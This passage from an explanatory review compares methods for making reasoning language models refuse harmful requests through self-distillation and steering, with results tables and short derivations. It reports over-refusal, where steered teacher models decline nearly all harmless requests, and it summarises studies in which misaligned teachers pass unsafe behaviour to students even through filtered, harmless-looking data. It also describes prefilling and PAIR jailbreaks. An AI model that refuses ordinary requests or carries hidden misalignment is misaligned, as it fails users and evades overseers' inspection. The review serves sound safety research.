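| | Reasoning | 53.77 | 53.54 | 52.20 | 57.30 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Unwanted answers | 39.11 | 33.73 | 13.59 | 19.09 |
| | Reasoning | 67.68 | 64.07 | 64.51 | 67.57 |

ThinkSafe had the lowest rate of unwanted answers for six of the seven students in the main experiment. For the seventh, R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 was safer but lowered reasoning by about three points. ThinkSafe also worked on larger models, reducing unwanted answers from 17.44% to 3.04% for Qwen3-14B and from 19.72% to 5.58% for Qwen3-32B, while reasoning stayed within half a point of its original level.

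Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results of teacher-written data to mismatch, but SafeChain's results also fit a simpler explanation, that its answers have a certain safety level and training on them moves each student towards it. All four students that began with more than 39% unwanted answers improved after training on SafeChain, and all five that began below 36% got worse. The Qwen students from 4B to 32B all finished between 29% and 34%. Nearly all of Qwen3-4B's decline came from StrongREJECT, where harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 41.2%. Harmful answers fell slightly on WildJailbreak, the source of SafeChain's prompts.

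The STAR-1 result is also hard to explain by mismatch alone. Lee and colleagues measured each dataset's *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the student is choosing between at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's, so STAR-1 was much less like the student's own writing. Yet the student reasoned no worse after training on STAR-1, perhaps because 1,000 examples were too few to do much damage.

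A student can lose reasoning ability even when it trains on its own answers. When ThinkSafe removed the reasoning from its refusals but left it in the harmless answers, Qwen3-4B's reasoning score fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. ThinkSafe suggests that switching between answers with and without reasoning disrupts the way the student normally responds. A good match therefore depends on the form of the answers as well as on which model wrote them.

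Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's data and judged harmfulness in the tests, which could have favoured ThinkSafe. But it rejected only 0.35% of Qwen3-4B's answers to harmful prompts, so filtering can't have done much to fit the student to its classifications. Filtering with WildGuard instead gave almost the same result, 4.86% compared with 5.05% for Llama Guard 3.

### Compared with reinforcement learning

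Reinforcement learning can also train the student on its own answers, with a guard model's safety score as the reward. Lee and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, a common algorithm. The student generated eight answers to each prompt, and those that Llama Guard 3 rated more likely to be safe received a higher reward. They also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the student generates the answers and a copy of it that has the refusal instruction supplies token probabilities.

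| Method | Unwanted answers | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.1 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.5 |

The KL term in the last row trains the student to match the frozen copy's probabilities on harmless answers, rather than only their text. Adding it more than made up for the lost reasoning and took little extra time.

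GRPO probably did worse on safety because the student had to produce refusals before it could be rewarded for them. The instruction makes refusals common from the start. The comparison covers only the smallest student, so it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would work with a larger model that already refuses more often.

### Teachers from other families

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of similarity by swapping teachers between models of about the same size. They gave each teacher the refusal instruction and trained the other model on its answers. Unwanted answers from R1-Distill-1.5B fell by 14.3 points with Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher and by 8.0 points when it taught itself. For the 7B R1-Distill model, the reported gains were 25.3 with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and 14.3 when it taught itself.

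The outside teacher improved safety more in both cases, but every exchange damaged reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on answers from R1-Distill-1.5B. The teacher's similarity to the student seems to matter more than its strength for preserving the student's abilities, but not for making the student safe.

These models are also more closely related than their names suggest. The two R1-Distill students were Qwen models that DeepSeek had retrained. Different training alone was apparently enough to create a harmful mismatch. A teacher with a separate origin might match the student even less closely, and its tokenizer would add another difficulty if the student learned from its probabilities.

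Larger teachers from the student's own family didn't reliably help either. Lee and colleagues compared teachers by dividing the change in reasoning by the gain in safety. On this ratio, R1-Distill-1.5B did better with itself as the teacher than with the 8B model. But a teacher can score worse on the ratio and still produce a large gain in safety, so the result is of limited use to a provider that would accept a small loss of reasoning.

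A provider could compromise by taking refusals from a safer outside teacher and using the student's own answers to harmless prompts. According to the formula for KL cost, this would remove the outside teacher's KL cost on those prompts. Lee and colleagues didn't test this mixture, and the experiment with shortened refusals suggests that combining two styles of answer in one dataset can cause problems.

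### Choosing the instruction

If the teacher is a copy of the student, the instruction makes it a better model to learn from. The KAIST self-taught models had no such instruction, which helps to explain why they stayed close to where they started. OPSA, the method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), includes a search for the best instruction before training.

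They measure an instruction $c$ by its *teacher flip rate*:

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{\text{harmful prompts answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with it}}{\text{all harmful prompts tested}}$$

If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful prompts unsafely and the instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 45%. This model's flip rate can't exceed 60%, so flip rates are useful for comparing instructions on the same model but not for comparing models.

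Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and trained students with three of them. The mild one told the model to "refuse silently". The firm one ruled out academic or hypothetical answers as well, and the strict one made a brief refusal the only allowed action. After training on 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of harmless ones, the students had these average results:

| Student | Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful answers on HarmBench | Refusals of harmless WildJailbreak prompts |
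|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mild | 11.0 | 73.0 | 0.3 |
| | Firm | 71.3 | 11.4 | 24.8 |
| | Strict | 77.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mild | 19.0 | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| | Firm | 58.0 | 15.9 | 8.8 |
| | Strict | 66.3 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Mild | 9.0 | 75.8 | 4.1 |
| | Firm | 35.0 | 40.1 | 16.6 |
| | Strict | 54.3 | 34.7 | 16.5 |

All three students gave fewer harmful answers as the flip rate rose. With only three instructions per student, this is weak evidence for the exact ranking but good evidence that an ineffective instruction makes a poor teacher. The instructions also differ in strictness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the flip rate would predict results for equally strict instructions.

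The paper claims that over-refusal didn't rise with the flip rate, but its figures show a clear increase from the mild instruction to the other two. The flip rate doesn't account for harmless prompts, so an instruction that made the model refuse everything could get the best possible score. A provider that selects instructions by flip rate should also check how they affect responses to harmless requests.

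In the main experiment, OPSA trained on all 40,000 SafeChain prompts. The student writes an answer without the instruction, and the frozen copy, which is given the instruction, provides its probabilities for each next token. For harmless prompts, the copy gets an instruction to help instead. The loss is an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL.

Fu and colleagues found that the copy with the refusal instruction differed from the student mainly in the first 10 tokens, especially on words such as "Sure" and "Here". Because a closely matched teacher agrees with the student on most tokens, the training signal is concentrated on the choice between complying and refusing. An outside teacher would also change the student's style and reasoning, whether or not they needed correcting.

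Across five students, OPSA's rate of unwanted answers was 4.0 points lower than that of a reproduction of ThinkSafe, and its reasoning and coding score was 3.0 points higher. Both methods use a copy of the student as the teacher, so the difference can't be due to one teacher's weights being closer to the student's. It may be due to on-policy training, or to OPSA's extra instruction for harmless prompts, which ThinkSafe lacks. Four of the five students refused fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts with OPSA than with ThinkSafe.

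Fu and colleagues also tested both methods against jailbreaks, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge instead of Llama Guard 3. The *prefilling* attack starts the model's output with words that suggest compliance. On R1-Distill-1.5B, it succeeded 53.2% of the time before training, 14.3% after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. Against PAIR, which keeps rewriting the prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe for three of the five students. Correcting the first few tokens seems to protect best against attacks that target those tokens.

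### A teacher that refuses almost everything

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by adding the refusal feature to the activations of a copy of the student at every token. Across four Qwen and Llama models, the steered copies complied with less than 0.1% of harmful requests on average. A short system prompt was much less reliable at producing refusals, and lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average attack success rate only from 4.59% to 4.46%.

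The steered copies also refused 97% to 100% of 805 harmless AlpacaEval requests. When asked who Larry Page is, one declined and mentioned hacking and fraud. Yet their students refused only 1% to 4% of the same requests, close to the original models' rates of 1% to 2%. Three features of the training help to explain this:

- The student trains on its own answers to 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The teacher's refusals are appropriate for all of these prompts, and its mistakes on harmless prompts never enter the training data.
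- The loss covers only 50 tokens, which Li and colleagues select before training. They let the teacher refuse harmless requests and find the tokens whose probabilities the steering raises most consistently, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".
- The loss pulls the student only part of the way towards the teacher, because it adds up the terms of the reverse KL divergence for those 50 tokens and leaves out the rest.

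With $q_v$ for the student's probability of token $v$ and $p_v$ for the teacher's, the loss at each position is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} q_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

where $S$ is the set of 50 tokens. A full KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions match. Each term of this partial sum, taken alone, is smallest when $q_v = p_v/e$, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the probabilities so that the 50 tokens summed to 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct became safer, with its attack success rate falling to 0.21% instead of 1.48%, but its average capability score dropped from 69.2 to 66.1.

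It is less clear which of the three features prevents over-refusal. When the researchers applied the loss to the whole vocabulary, maths and coding scores fell by 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.9 for Llama-3.2-3B, so limiting the tokens protects some abilities. But they didn't measure refusals of harmless requests in that experiment. AlpacaEval also contains mostly ordinary requests, and the paper doesn't report results on a test such as XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

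SafeSteer shows that a teacher only needs to give useful guidance on the prompts where it is used, even if it is a poor chatbot. A teacher also used on harmless prompts would need to be much better at telling them apart from harmful ones. In the Qualcomm experiment, for example, a student copied its guard's unnecessary refusals.

A teacher that always refuses harmful requests doesn't guarantee a large improvement. The attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although both teachers refused every harmful test request. The Llama students trained with a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain much of the difference. The method can also reduce capability, as it did when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct sampled its answers at temperature 1 and its average score fell from 60.1 to 55.6.

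### What a self-teacher can't supply

All three papers accept a version of the objection that a model can't teach itself what it doesn't know. ThinkSafe and OPSA need a student that can recognise or refuse harmful requests when told to, and SafeSteer needs a refusal feature strong enough to produce refusals. A base model with no safety training may have neither, so it may need an outside teacher or a set of written refusals first.

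R1-Distill-1.5B is an example of this limit. Even the strict instruction had a flip rate of only 54% on it, and the model still gave harmful answers to 53% of HarmBench requests after ThinkSafe. It is also one of the students that gained more safety from a Qwen teacher than from itself. An outside teacher is therefore most attractive when the student has little safety of its own to recover.

ThinkSafe and OPSA partly avoid this objection because they use the dataset's labels to tell the teacher which prompts are harmful. The student only has to know how to refuse. With suitable labels, a model could learn to refuse requests it had never considered harmful, much as Qwen3-8B learned to decline political manipulation from refusals it had written itself. After training, it would still have to recognise similar requests without a label.

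A self-teacher is also unlikely to make refusals more durable, as SafeLM did, because it has the same weights as the student it teaches.

### Shared starting weights

A teacher and student can also be similar in that they began training from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues made a teacher prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, but mainly when the two models had started from the same weights.

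A short calculation shows why a common origin matters. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. If $\delta$ is small, their outputs on a prompt differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output depends on each weight. One training step on the squared difference between the outputs, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J\delta$. The dot product of this change with $\delta$ is

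$$\eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. The argument fails for models with different origins, because $\delta$ is then large and the approximation breaks down. The prompt still affects the size of the step, which is zero if the two models already give the same output.

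Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied the case where the hidden trait is dangerous. They fine-tuned aligned models on bad advice and similar harmful answers in one narrow area, which made the models misbehave beyond that area. Each then taught a fresh copy of its original model, using harmless prompts. For students that trained on the teacher's answers, a judge model first removed any that looked unsafe. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

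| Model and training method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned teacher | 52.1 | 49.8 | 46.5 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text | 29.8 | 27.1 | 26.3 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text and probabilities | 39.9 | 39.7 | 36.0 |
| Student trained on-policy | 41.2 | 38.9 | 36.5 |

The teacher wrote none of the text that the on-policy students were trained on. It only scored the tokens in their own answers, but they still picked up most of its bad behaviour. Removing the students' unsafe answers before each update made almost no difference. So inspecting the training text isn't enough to rule out this transfer, even when the student wrote all of it.

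The researchers then varied the teacher and the author of the text separately, using one model with bad habits in medical tutoring and another with bad habits in sports summaries. The student's average rate of misaligned answers depended far more on which model supplied the probabilities than on which wrote the text. With the medical model as teacher, the rate was 52.8% on text by the medical model and 51.7% on text by the sports model. With the sports model as teacher, it was 12.8% and 16.4%.

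The choice of prompts still affected how much the student learned. Llama students trained on-policy on varied everyday prompts gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time, and those trained on maths problems did so 24.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. This fits the calculation, because a teacher that gives bad medical advice probably differs little from the student on a maths problem. But even training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on a maths dataset's correct solutions raised the rate to 21.8%.

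The same influence can also repair a misaligned model. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students on everyday prompts after narrow fine-tuning had misaligned them. All three training methods reduced misaligned answers to near the original models' levels. Distillation from an aligned teacher also reversed the misalignment when done on the same text that had caused it.

That last result was possible because the student learned to match the aligned teacher's next-token probabilities at each position rather than to reproduce the text. Those probabilities would often have favoured something safer than the word that came next. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text would have trained the student to predict the unsafe word. Repairing a model this way therefore requires access to the teacher's probabilities.

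The students had been aligned before the researchers misaligned them, so the teacher was restoring behaviour the students had recently lost. The experiment doesn't show that an aligned teacher could do the same for a base model or a student from another family. It also measured bad advice and similar faults rather than compliance with harmful requests. But a provider whose aligned model has become unsafe during customer fine-tuning is in a similar position, and the original model is a promising teacher for repairing the fine-tuned one.
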